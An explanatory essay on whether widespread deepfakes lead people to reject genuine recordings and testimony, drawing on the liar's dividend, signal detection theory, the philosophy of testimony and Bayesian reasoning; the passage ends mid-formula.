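# Can widespread synthetic media make people distrust authentic evidence and testimony?

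## The claim and how it can be tested

On 12 March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave his first press briefing of the war with Iran. Social media users who counted six fingers on one of his hands in a screenshot concluded that AI had made the video and that he was dead. Three days later he posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands to show five fingers on each, and people called that video fake too.

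Both videos were genuine. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, compared the café's interior with earlier footage and found that they matched. The café had also posted its own pictures of the visit. The apparent sixth finger was caused by light on his palm. Forensic researchers explained this at the time, but the explanation had little effect. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?* that doubters shared a result from a detector that had rated the café video 96.9 per cent AI-generated. A detector is software that estimates from a file alone whether it is synthetic.

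Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that shows a real person doing or saying something that did not happen. Most public discussion of deepfakes concerns the people who believe them. In the Netanyahu episode, people instead refused to believe an authentic recording. A recording is authentic if it shows an event that took place and nobody has altered it in a way that misleads about that event. People could also come to reject authentic testimony, meaning any statement that someone offers to others as true, in court or out of it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), on the conflict in Sudan, distinguishes in its title between actual deepfakes, which lead people to believe falsehoods, and perceived ones, which lead them to reject the truth.

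### Chesney and Citron's argument

Two American legal scholars, Chesney and Citron (2019), gave the worry its best-known form in *Deep Fakes*. They first described the harms that follow when people believe a fake, such as manipulated elections, public panics and ruined reputations. They then added a harm they considered different in kind, because the liar denies something true.

Suppose a genuine recording supports an accusation. The accused person could forge a second recording that contradicts it, but somebody may expose the forgery. The accused could instead call the genuine recording a deepfake, which takes little effort and doesn't require any forgery. This works better the more the audience has heard about deepfakes, because people who know that video can be faked have a reason to doubt any video. Chesney and Citron called the benefit to the accused the liar's dividend, and wrote that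 it flows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger.

In 2019, *Deep Fakes* forecast effects beyond individual denials. News organisations that cannot authenticate footage quickly might hold back footage of real, disturbing events for fear of a hoax. People who already want to reject an unwelcome fact would have a respectable excuse. If the public lost faith in what it sees and hears, power would shift to whoever has the most prominent opinions, which would suit authoritarian leaders.

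The six-finger episode fits the forecast fairly well. Extra fingers were once a telltale sign of an AI image, and many people had learned to look for them. By 2026 generators had largely stopped making that mistake, so in this case teaching the public to spot fakes served mainly to discredit a real video. But one case can't settle much. Netanyahu had also missed a cabinet meeting, fabricated pictures of his body were circulating, and Iranian media were promoting the rumour that he was dead. Some of the same people would probably have believed it even if AI video had never existed, but there is no record of how many.

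### Four claims

"Synthetic media make people distrust what is real" runs together at least four claims:

1. Exposure: seeing synthetic content lowers people's belief in genuine content.
2. Warning: hearing about synthetic content lowers people's belief in genuine content.
3. Liar's dividend: a person who falsely calls genuine evidence fake gains by it.
4. Long-run decline: synthetic media cause trust in news, or in other people, to fall over the years.

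Spillover is a drop in belief in genuine material caused by exposure to synthetic material or by warnings about it. An experimenter can test either cause by randomly assigning people to see the fakes (or the warning) or something harmless, then asking everyone about the same genuine items. The two causes are hard to separate because a deepfake that completely fools viewers gives them no reason to doubt the next clip. They have to learn or suspect that it was fake, and then the exposure also acts as a kind of warning.

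Tests of the liar's dividend need a different outcome measure, one that shows whether the liar benefits. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) separately measured support for a politician, belief in the scandal and trust in the media. False claims of misinformation raised support for the politician without consistently lowering belief in the scandal or trust in the media. So a liar may benefit even when there is little or no spillover into general distrust. The public could also become warier of every recording without any particular liar benefiting.

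Testing for a long-run decline in trust requires surveys that repeat the same questions over many years, and then some way of finding the cause. Chesney and Citron themselves described distrust of traditional news as already mounting, and blamed politicians and broadcasters for stoking it for years. If trust was falling before deepfakes arrived and kept falling afterwards, that is weak evidence that deepfakes are to blame.

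### Belief, trust and caution

Belief is a judgement about whether a particular event happened, while trust in a source, such as a newspaper or a friend, is an expectation about what it will say in future. Trust in the media in general is vaguer, because one respondent may be thinking of a favourite newspaper and another of a television channel they loathe. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, someone who grows wary of unsourced clips may rely more on an outlet that checks them.

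Even with a single item, a person can doubt the picture and accept the event, so researchers have to choose which of the two to ask about. After a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodied backpack. The news agency AFP found that AI had very likely made the picture, though the children's deaths were real. One Reddit user quoted by Chopra wrote, "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real." Meanwhile, opposition and diaspora accounts were dismissing verified images of the casualties as AI-generated on grounds such as the lighting being too good, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) measured belief in an event by asking participants whether it had ever occurred.

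Some loss of belief is also correct. If forgeries become more common or harder to spot, a viewer who keeps believing clips as readily as before is making a mistake. Chopra's interviewees disagree about how far caution should go. Thomas Nowotny, who leads an AI research group at the University of Sussex, wants people to put photos, video and audio "on the same footing as hearsay". Hannah Covington of the News Literacy Project, a nonprofit, urges people not to let AI undermine their willingness to trust what they see and hear, because that is what bad actors are hoping for. If an experiment finds lower belief, researchers still need evidence about how much of the rejected material was genuine before they can call the change damage.

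### The truth default

Warnings reach people who are already inclined to trust. Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain lying and its detection, holds that people accept what others tell them and do not even consider deception unless something triggers suspicion. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives the example of psychology laboratories, where research assistants often pose as fellow participants and the real participants almost never suspect them. Levine came to see this credulity as an advantage, because communication could not function without it and most people are honest most of the time, so the default is usually right. The drawback is that lies that trigger no suspicion go undetected.

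In a 1990 experiment by Levine and Steven McCornack, warning people about possible deception made them less inclined to believe others, though they still leaned towards belief. Later studies found that suspicious people catch more lies but also wrongly reject more truths, so their overall accuracy stays about the same. Levine therefore advises suspicion only where deception is pervasive or especially harmful, because elsewhere it mostly makes people disbelieve things that are true.

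The theory also poses a problem for experiments, because asking participants whether a clip is real is itself a trigger. A control group that judges item after item as real or fake has already left the default. In daily life people seldom ask themselves this question; Tulin and colleagues cite research in which people assessed truth unprompted less than 10 per cent of the time. An experiment may therefore understate how a first warning affects someone who had no doubts, and overstate how much people doubt what they see while scrolling.

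### Discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory precisely describes Levine's pattern, in which people catch more lies but also reject more truths. The theory separates discrimination, which is how well a person tells genuine items from fakes, from response bias, which is a lean towards one answer whatever the item. If genuine items are the signal, calling a genuine item real is a hit and calling it fake is a miss. Calling a fake real is a false alarm, and calling it fake is a correct rejection. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms for true and false statements.

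The model supposes that each item leaves the viewer with an impression of genuineness, stronger on average for genuine items, though the two groups overlap. The viewer sets a threshold and says "real" to everything above it. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them:

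d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.842.

Suppose that before a warning a viewer calls 80 per cent of genuine items real, and 60 per cent of fakes. The z values are 0.842 and 0.253, which gives a d′ of 0.59 and a c of about −0.55, a marked lean towards "real". After the warning the viewer calls 63 per cent of genuine items real and 40 per cent of fakes. Now the z values are 0.332 and −0.253, d′ is still 0.59, and c has moved to −0.04, close to no lean at all. The viewer is no better at telling the two apart than before and has only become harder to convince. (Discrimination this weak is quite ordinary. People who sorted 18 videos for *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) averaged a d′ of 0.66 and got 62 per cent right.)

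| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine items called real | 80% | 63% |
| Fakes called real | 60% | 40% |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| c | −0.55 | −0.04 |
| Errors in 1,000 items, 950 of them genuine | 220 | about 372 |
| Errors in 1,000 items, 500 of them genuine | 400 | 385 |

Whether the warning helped depends on the share of fakes among the items the viewer sees afterwards. That share varies by platform and topic, but if we assume that 950 of every 1,000 items are genuine, the viewer makes 220 errors before the warning, rejecting 190 genuine items and believing 30 fakes. After the warning, the viewer makes about 372 errors, believing 10 fewer fakes but rejecting about 160 more genuine items. The warning would do more good than harm only if believing a fake were more than about sixteen times as harmful as rejecting a genuine item, which might be true in a case of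 fraud.

Many experiments show people equal numbers of genuine and fake items. In such a test, the same warning would count as a small success, with 385 errors instead of 400. It would also count as a success in a study that subtracted the percentage of fakes called real from the percentage of genuine items called real, since that gap widens from 20 points to 23. In this example, the warning adds errors when genuine items make up more than about 54 per cent of the total.

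People can get better at telling real images from fake ones without becoming more inclined to call images fake. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that d′ rose by 0.36 after training, with no significant shift in c. The analysts had studied real photographs with odd artefacts as well as AI-generated ones, so that they would not treat every flaw as proof of fakery.

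An average c can also hide a person's bias toward their own side. Hubeny and colleagues measure this myside bias, a lower threshold for accepting information that suits one's views than for information that does not. A partisan who believes every damaging clip of the other side and rejects every damaging clip of their own could have a c near zero. Such partisans matter more to the liar's dividend than the average viewer does, because an accused politician may need only supporters to accept the denial.

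Papers differ in the sign they use for c. Counting fakes as the signal reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged, so in both *Sure Enough to Share?* and the study of analysts a negative value means a lean towards "AI-generated". Tulin and colleagues also use negative values for a lean towards "fake". Their sample's average of −0.16 would be +0.16 on the table's scale, a slight lean towards disbelief, which Levine says he has never seen in his own data. *Misinformation effects in an online sample* uses the same sign as the table, with negative values for a lean towards "true".

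No one kind of evidence reaches all four claims.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | What entitles people to believe a recording or a witness | Whether anyone's belief has changed |
| Probability | How much doubt a given share of fakes justifies | What share people meet, or how they respond |
| Experiments with exposure or warnings | Whether either one lowers belief, and whether d′ or c moved | Whether the effect lasts, or arises where nobody asks "real or fake?" |
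| Experiments with false denials | Whether a denial wins support, and against which kind of evidence | How a denial fares once reporters and opponents answer it |
| Repeated surveys | Whether trust rose or fell, and among whom | Whether synthetic media were the cause |
| Recorded cases and court disputes | That people call genuine material fake, and what came of it | How common this is, or whether they would have denied it anyway |

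## Why people are entitled to trust testimony and recordings

A fall in trust in testimony and recordings is a loss only if people had good reason to trust them before. Levine's truth default describes how readily people accept what others tell them, but not whether they should. Philosophers have debated that question about testimony since the eighteenth century, and more recently about photographs and video.

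Suppose Marta tells her neighbour Tom that last night she saw two police officers beating a man outside the railway station. The next morning, an anonymous account posts a twenty-second clip that appears to show it. That evening, a reporter for the city newspaper publishes the same clip under her own name, adding that she has the original file and has interviewed the person who filmed it. Tom knows that software could have produced such a clip in minutes. How much that should trouble him depends on why he was entitled to believe Marta, or a video, in the first place.

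### Checking the speaker

Hume argues in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that a report is evidence like any other. People believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and a wise person believes each report only as firmly as experience supports. The chapter "Of Miracles" lists grounds for suspicion, such as witnesses who contradict each other, stand to gain, or insist too much. A wise person accepts a report of a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the report to be false than for the event to have happened. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces the right to believe a speaker to what the hearer has perceived, remembered and inferred.

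For a follower of Hume, how far to trust Marta depends on how often people like her invent such stories, not on how easily they could. Witnesses have always been able to make up a beating, and video software has not changed how often they do. The software probably has made anonymous clips false more often, so Tom's confidence in the clip should fall accordingly. But Tom has hardly ever witnessed an event and then compared it with a video posted online. Nearly everything he knows about how many clips are fake came from journalists, fact-checkers and friends. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected to Hume in *Testimony* (1992) that the experience supposed to justify trust in testimony consists mostly of more testimony.

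Elizabeth Fricker defends a more modest reductionism in *Against Gullibility*, which argues against the idea that a hearer may assume, without evidence, that any speaker is trustworthy unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. In her view, hearers must watch the particular speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, but they needn't show that testimony in general is reliable. Tom can do this with Marta because he knows whether she exaggerates, what she thinks of the police and whether she walks home past the station. He can't do it with the anonymous clip, which gives him no speaker to watch. He can study the clip itself, but that can mislead him, as it misled the people who counted six fingers on Netanyahu's hand. He can also assess the reporter, though he knows her only through her past articles.

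Watching speakers may help less than Fricker supposes. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) uses psychological research on lie detection to argue that monitoring a speaker is no more reliable than trusting blindly. That agrees with the studies in which suspicious people caught more lies but also rejected more truths. However, in most of this research, people judge strangers by their manner. Finding out that Marta was in another city last night would give Tom a much better check on what she says than studying her face.

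### Trust as the starting point

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, rejected Hume's view that trust in testimony comes from experience. If it did, trust would grow with age, but small children believe nearly everything and learn from experience when not to. Reid concluded that people are born with two matching tendencies, to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. In "Content Preservation" (1993), the American philosopher Tyler Burge developed this idea into a principle about what people have a right to believe. Hearers may accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. Coady agrees, and argues that a community whose reports were mostly false could not have a shared language.

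On this view, trust needs no prior evidence, but evidence can defeat it. Tom might learn that the station was closed and empty last night, which counts against the story, or that Marta was drunk, which counts against her as a source. The bare fact that people can lie counts against neither. Everybody has always known it, and if it defeated Marta's claim, it would defeat every other claim too. The same reasoning seems to apply to the clip. To distrust it, Tom would need a more specific reason than "videos can be faked", such as a record of earlier fakes from the same account.

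The protection has a limit, because evidence that a problem is common can be a good reason to doubt a particular case. A traveller who learns that half the taxi drivers at an airport overcharge has reason to question the next driver's price, even if she knows nothing else about that driver. So Tom may trust clips by default only while fakes are a fairly small share of what he sees.

Tom could lose knowledge even sooner. In *Video on demand*, Harris (2021) recalls a well-known example in which a driver in a district full of barn façades happens to look at a real barn. Her belief that it is a barn is true, but only by luck, and many philosophers deny that she knows it. If Tom's feed were full of fakes, he might be in the same position when he believed a genuine clip, even if he had not been careless. Harris raises this possibility in a note but sets it aside to focus on more practical worries.

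### Taking someone's word

Richard Moran's "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005) begins by objecting to treating what people say as evidence. If Tom treats Marta's story that way, he treats her as he would a thermometer, as something from which he can infer a fact. But by telling him the story, Marta took responsibility for its truth and invited him to rely on her, and he can reproach her if it proves false. In Moran's account, this assurance gives Tom his reason to believe her.

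Moran discusses the philosopher H. P. Grice's contrast between a photograph and a drawing. A man who finds a photograph of his wife embracing someone else learns something from it, even if nobody meant him to see it. He learns nothing from a drawing of the same scene unless he thinks the person who drew it is telling him that it happened. Synthetic video blurs this contrast because when a clip takes no more effort to make than a sketch, someone has to take responsibility for its accuracy, as with a sketch.

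The anonymous clip therefore gives Tom no assurance, while the newspaper's version comes with the reporter's. Marta's assurance is still as good as ever when she talks to him in person. If her story arrives as a voice message, though, Tom may wonder whether she recorded it, and nobody vouches for what a cloned voice says. On this account, synthetic media threaten testimony mainly through impersonation, and Tom can repair much of the damage by calling Marta back.

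### Recordings as a check on speakers

Easy fabrication only slightly weakens people's entitlement to trust Marta's word on any of the three accounts, but it weakens their entitlement to trust the clip considerably more. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings help keep testimony honest. Rini leaves the dispute between the accounts open and asks what gives speakers a motive to be sincere and careful. Part of the answer is reputation, since people who keep passing on falsehoods become known as liars or fools, and the rest involves cameras and microphones.

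People can use recordings to correct false testimony. In 1974 President Nixon's aides were still telling the public that he had known nothing of the Watergate cover-up. Then he handed over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official at Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording of their interview. He kept denying it, saying he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he heard his own voice only through his body. The public didn't believe him, and he had to resign.

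Recordings can also mislead people who rely on them too much. Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination helped investigators reconcile the accounts of witnesses who had heard shots from different directions. But the journalist Max Holland believes that the first shot came before Zapruder started filming, and that the investigators were wrong to assume all three shots were fired during the film.

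Rini puts more weight on a second effect, which is that people who know a camera may have been running have a reason to tell the truth, even if no recording turns up. After Donald Trump fired FBI director James Comey in May 2017, Comey alleged that the president had wanted his help suppressing an investigation. Trump hinted on Twitter that he had tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had none. Many observers took this as support for Comey, who must have remembered Nixon's tapes and would hardly have risked lying about a conversation in the Oval Office. The effect is limited to public events, because few people expect to be recorded at home. But Marta is describing something that happened on a street where several people may have had their phones out.

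This second premise matters most to Rini's conclusion but has the least evidence behind it. Rini suspects that false testimony has become much rarer since recording became common, but nobody has measured this. The closest evidence, on how people behave when they are being filmed, is mixed. Hyska's *Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization* reports that some research found police used force less often after they began wearing body cameras. A large study in the Washington, DC area found no detectable effect on the use of force, citizens' complaints or the outcome of court cases. Officers can switch these cameras off, and the public seldom sees the footage, so bystanders filming on their phones might well have more effect.

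### Is watching a video like seeing the event?

Rini argues that a recording can settle a dispute between witnesses because it is not another witness's testimony. She takes this idea from the philosophy of photography. Kendall Walton argued in 1984 that people who look at a photograph literally see the object in it, much as they see distant things through a telescope. Dan Cavedon-Taylor makes the more modest claim that photographs give viewers perceptual knowledge, while paintings give them only testimony.

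Rini once saw a painting in a Berlin gallery of a Greek temple at Agrigento, which she had visited, and felt that something was wrong with it. She later confirmed from a photograph that the view was impossible. The painter had rearranged the scene to please the eye, and she believed the photograph over him without hesitation. If deepfakes became common, she argues, viewers would have to rely on a video's maker as they rely on a painter. The clip of the beating would then be one more piece of testimony, only as reliable as its maker, and people could not use it to correct anyone else's account.

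Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that watching a video was never like using one's own eyes. He draws on Sanford Goldberg's work on instruments, in which somebody who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even without thinking of them. Viewers of a photograph similarly depend on a practice of taking, processing and publishing pictures. Dominic Lopes, a philosopher of photography, thinks news photographs remained credible after Photoshop because the profession punishes manipulation, even though it is easy. People have always broken the rules of the practice too, by cutting footage misleadingly, changing its speed or giving it a false caption. For Habgood-Coote, deepfakes therefore lower the standing of video to some degree without changing what kind of evidence it is. He also doubts that testimony has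 to be checked against something other than testimony, since witnesses can check each other's accounts.

Harris reaches a similar conclusion by considering where footage comes from. In a later essay, *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, he borrows Barry Stroud's thought experiment about a man locked in a room full of television screens. The man can't tell whether the pictures match anything outside, and comparing the screens won't help him, because they could all be part of the same deception. Viewers of online video face a milder version of this problem. Harris suggests that they consider who is showing the pictures. Footage from a reputable broadcaster is strong evidence, while footage from an anonymous account is weak evidence however realistic it looks. For Tom, then, the anonymous clip should add little to Marta's word, while the reporter's clip should add a great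 deal. Trusted channels can also fail, as they did in July 2020, when hackers used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than a hundred others to promote a bitcoin scam.

Hyska thinks that these replies concede most of what is at stake. If a video is only as trustworthy as its source, it no longer persuades people who don't already trust that source. The difficulty of faking film also reinforced the norms against it. Even a silent film ran at about 16 frames a second, so a forger had to alter 16 photographs consistently for every second of film.

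Hyska's argument is stronger for anonymous footage, because nobody can fire an anonymous account the way an editor can fire a photographer who cheats. When George Holliday filmed Los Angeles police beating Rodney King with a camcorder in 1991, viewers did not need to know whether he was honest, because a bystander could hardly have faked the footage. Bystanders' clips have now lost that advantage, which will most hurt people whom the public tends to disbelieve. The replies hold up well for the reporter's clip, since Tom already needed to trust newspapers to some degree before deepfakes and can continue to do so.

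### Whether doubt will spread to every recording

Rini is pessimistic because she predicts what she calls backstop crises, in which somebody important denies a damaging recording, experts argue on television for days about lip movements, and people end up believing whichever side they already liked. These crises do harm even if nobody believes a fake, because people who have seen one seemingly conclusive tape disputed will wonder about the next. Rini admits that if a tape of Trump conspiring with Russian agents had surfaced in 2020, she would have doubted it herself, although she was no admirer of his. If speakers can dismiss any recording as a deepfake, they also have less to fear from being recorded and less reason to be truthful, so trusting strangers becomes less reasonable.

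Photoshop had been around for decades without any such collapse, and Rini gives four reasons why video might be different:

- Moving pictures with sound grip people more than stills do.
- Forgers can now answer a challenge quickly. When a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her in 2016, the campaign said that none of the cameras present had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which was convincing because nobody could have faked both so fast.
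- Software can turn out conflicting videos in bulk. Governments that want their citizens to trust nothing already do this with false news stories.
- Video has been propping up photographs. People who see a suspicious photograph ask for the footage, and they have nothing further to ask for when they doubt the footage.

The last reason seems the most important. It would explain why doctored photographs did so little damage, and it implies that the damage will come when video becomes unreliable.

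Against this, Habgood-Coote points out that people have lived through widespread fakery before. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits with ghosts in them, made by exposing the plate more than once. After his trial in 1869, the New York *World* asked who could now trust a photograph, and feared for private reputations and for future historians. After the defeat of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert photographed posed actors and empty settings separately, replaced the actors' heads with those of Communards, pasted the figures into the settings and sold the results as pictures of the rebels' crimes. Film-makers used toy boats to recreate sea battles of the Spanish-American War. "Everybody 'fakes'", the editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898. Courts also worried about photographs, and according to *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, the compromises they reached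 offer a ready framework for dealing with deepfakes.

The historian Andie Tucher, on whom Habgood-Coote relies here, argues that the faking of news pictures ended because journalists had come to see themselves as professionals committed to fact, not because cameras improved. These journalists turned "fake", once a neutral word for a technique, into an insult. Press photographers followed them, and by the middle of the twentieth century readers could reasonably expect a news photograph to be genuine.

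This history is evidence against any claim that faked recordings are unprecedented or that trust can never recover from them, but it also suggests that recovery can take decades. Reporters had settled their norms by the late 1890s, yet the New York *Evening Graphic* was still printing composite scandal pictures in the 1920s and 1930s. Rini concluded, more cautiously, that the transition would be very hard on people because nobody alive has had to manage without recordings, and a transition of thirty years or more would support her conclusion. The norms also took hold in a small profession that could shame its members, whereas the people who post clips today don't belong to one. Habgood-Coote supported his case in 2023 with the clumsiness of the deepfakes then in circulation, such as one of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on his neck. Deepfakes have since improved too much for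 that evidence to hold, but the historical argument doesn't depend on it.

Don Fallis argued that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept this but deny that it is a serious threat, because many animal signals remain informative despite cheating. Biologists have described several mechanisms that keep signals honest enough to be useful. Sender and receiver may want the same thing, as hungry chicks and their parents do. A signal may be physically hard to fake, like the vibrations by which a funnel-web spider reveals its weight to a rival. Cheating may be a greater burden than honesty, as a magnificent tail would be for a sickly peacock. Or the group may punish cheats, as rhesus monkeys punish those that find food and keep quiet about it. Photography has counterparts to all of these. Buyers and sellers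 both want accurate pictures of a flat, cameras work largely automatically, fakes take more skill than snapshots, and newspapers punish photographers who cheat.

Two of these supports have weakened badly. In 2022, making a convincing deepfake required a powerful graphics processor, editing skills and a large stock of footage. By 2026, a typed description is often enough, and a generated clip of a beating can be made without footage of any real person. Atencia-Linares and Artiga concede that a signal can lose its force if faking it becomes as easy as sending it honestly. The remaining supports, common interest and punishment, are both much stronger for the reporter than for the anonymous account.

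They have two further arguments that do not depend on how hard faking is. The first is about how much harm mistakes do. A bee does well to keep visiting flowers even if most are empty, as long as a wasted visit does little harm and missing a full flower does a lot. In the same way, if most fakes were harmless cat videos, people would do best to go on trusting video. But people don't have to treat all videos the same way. Tom can believe every cat video and still hesitate over the police clip, where either mistake would be serious.

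Their other argument is that fakes depend on people trusting genuine recordings. Harmless milk snakes benefit from looking like venomous coral snakes only while predators fear the pattern, so mimics can't multiply without limit. Forgers likewise need people to trust video. This is a good reason to expect some balance between genuine and fake clips, as long as the forgers want people to believe them. But the limit doesn't apply to the police officer who wants people to disbelieve a genuine clip, because his denial works better the less they trust video. It also doesn't apply to a government that floods the internet with fakes so that people will stop trying to work out what is true.

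### Believing it and knowing that others believe it

So far Tom has been deciding alone what to believe. Hyska looks at what a group can do with a video, using the distinction between mutual and common knowledge from the theory of coordination. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on.

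Hyska imagines a small town whose residents trust the mayor and nobody else. One night each resident looks out of the window, sees the mayor stealing public money, and assumes that no one else saw. One resident, Betty, filmed the theft and plays the video at a town meeting. The residents already know that the mayor is a thief, but they learn from the video that everyone else knows too. In a second version, the residents have often fallen for deepfakes and are aware of each other's wariness. When Betty plays the same video, each resident can tell that it is genuine, having watched the theft, but can't tell whether the others accept it. The theft never becomes common knowledge, even though every resident still knows that the mayor stole the money.

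This affects what people do, because many will act only if they expect others to join them. Suppose that Marta's whole street saw the beating, and that a resident is deciding whether to sign a complaint. In Hyska's scheme, she gains 1 by signing if the others know what happened, loses 1 by signing if they don't, and gets 0 if she doesn't sign. If p is her estimate of the chance that they know, the expected value of signing is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. If the police then call the video a deepfake, and her estimate of the chance that her neighbours believe it drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the value of signing drops from 0.6 to −0.2. She is still just as sure of what she saw, but she doesn't sign.

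Hyska's other character would rather leave the police alone. If he does nothing, he gains 1 when the neighbours don't know that he knows and loses 1 when they do. If he joins in, he gets 0. He has no excuse for doing nothing after a public screening of an undisputed video, but he has one again if the video is disputed.

Hyska's real example is the video of George Floyd's murder by Minneapolis police in 2020. An estimated 15 to 26 million Americans joined the protests that followed. They included Black Americans who had long known about police violence, so the video can't have moved them simply by informing them. Hyska grants that nobody can separate the effect of the video from that of the news reports. Mass movements also don't require video, since the #MeToo protests against sexual violence relied mostly on women's spoken and written accounts.

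Real communities have more trust than Hyska's town, so the reporter's clip could still create common knowledge on Marta's street. For that to happen, residents must both trust the newspaper and know that the others trust it, which is hard for people who have never met or who disagree about politics. Hyska expects common knowledge to survive in some groups, where people already know that they trust the same sources.

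### What experiments could check

These are mostly theories about what people may reasonably believe, so a philosopher can answer a study that conflicts with one by saying that the participants were unreasonable. The theories predict what people will trust only if people's habits of trust roughly follow the reasons that justify them.

On that assumption, one experiment could test several of the views. Every participant reads Marta's testimony. One group reads nothing else, a second also sees the clip from the anonymous account, and a third also sees it from the named reporter. Half of each group first learns how easily anyone can fake a video. The researchers then ask participants whether the beating happened, whether most other people would believe that it did, and whether they would sign a complaint. A few of the predictions need an extra condition, such as one in which a reporter describes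 the beating without showing footage.

| View | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's reductionism | Belief in the clip follows the share of fakes that people think they meet | The warning works equally well on people who think fakes are rare |
| Fricker's reductionism | People who scrutinise a speaker get a higher d′ | Scrutiny moves only c, as Michaelian's argument suggests |
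| Default entitlement | A general warning does little, and news that this account has posted fakes does a lot | The general warning does as much as the specific news |
| Assurance | A reporter who vouches for the clip persuades more than a detector with the same record of accuracy | The two persuade equally |
| Rini | After the warning, the reporter's clip persuades no better than her written word | The clip still adds a good deal to her word |
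| Habgood-Coote and Harris | The warning hurts the anonymous clip and largely spares the reporter's | It hurts both equally |
| Atencia-Linares and Artiga | Belief holds up better where a mistake would cost little | Belief in harmless and serious clips falls equally |
| Hyska | Estimates of what others believe fall further than people's own belief, and fewer sign | The warning leaves estimates of others' belief unchanged |

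Studies that measure only whether participants themselves believe a clip would miss the effect that Hyska describes. Testing Rini's claim that cameras keep speakers honest requires an experiment on speakers instead of viewers. Researchers could offer participants money to misreport something they had watched, mention that a camera may have been running, and tell half of them that a claim of fakery usually succeeds. If Rini is right, that half will lie more often. The results would apply better to ordinary witnesses like Marta than to presidents, because no participant would risk a career by lying in a laboratory.

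## How far a rational viewer should discount a genuine recording

Most of the philosophers above would accept that Tom should trust the anonymous clip somewhat less than he would have before AI could fake one. He can use probability theory to calculate how much less, if he can estimate how often such clips appear when the event they show didn't happen.

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, based his argument on an account of information by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A video carries the information that an event happened if the video is more likely to appear when the event happened than when it didn't. As *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* sets out, the amount of information depends on the ratio of the two chances:

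likelihood ratio = P(video | event) / P(video | no event)

A viewer multiplies the odds she gave the event beforehand by this ratio to get the odds she should give it after watching.

Fallis's example is a video of a politician taking a bribe. Suppose a viewer starts by thinking there is a 1 in 100 chance that he took one, which is odds of 1 to 99. If he did, there is a 1 in 10 chance that a video of it would surface. If he didn't, the chance that one would surface anyway is 1 in 10,000, because faking video is hard. Seeing the video should therefore multiply her odds by 1,000, which makes her about 91 per cent sure that he took the bribe. If easily made deepfakes raise the chance of a video surfacing without a bribe to 1 in 1,000, her odds should rise only 100-fold, which leaves her about 50 per cent sure even if the video she watched is genuine.

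The ratio also depends on its top half, the chance that a real event leaves a video behind. Phones have made this much more likely, and a tenfold rise in that chance would cancel out a tenfold rise in the chance of a fake. The ratio also differs between viewers, because each needs to count only the fakes that would fool her. Harris (2022) points out in *Real Fakes* that a harmless mimic makes a coral snake's stripes less informative to a novice but not to a snake expert.

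Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, explain that when the ratio falls, people who keep trusting video will pick up more false beliefs, while people who suspend judgement will miss true ones. A high probability also doesn't always amount to knowledge. Someone holding one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* uses such cases to argue that a low chance of meeting a good deepfake isn't enough for viewers to gain knowledge from video.

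### Adding detectors and signatures

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend this reasoning to a voter who sees a political recording online. Their model has four quantities:

- π is the share of circulating political recordings that are synthetic.
- k is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signed provenance record, which forgers are assumed to be unable to imitate. (The book calls this c.)
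- s is the detector's sensitivity, the chance that it flags a synthetic recording.
- f is the detector's false-positive rate, the chance that it flags a genuine one.

For an unsigned recording that the detector has not flagged, Bayes' theorem gives

P(genuine | unsigned, passes) = (1−π)(1−k)(1−f) / [(1−π)(1−k)(1−f) + π(1−s)]

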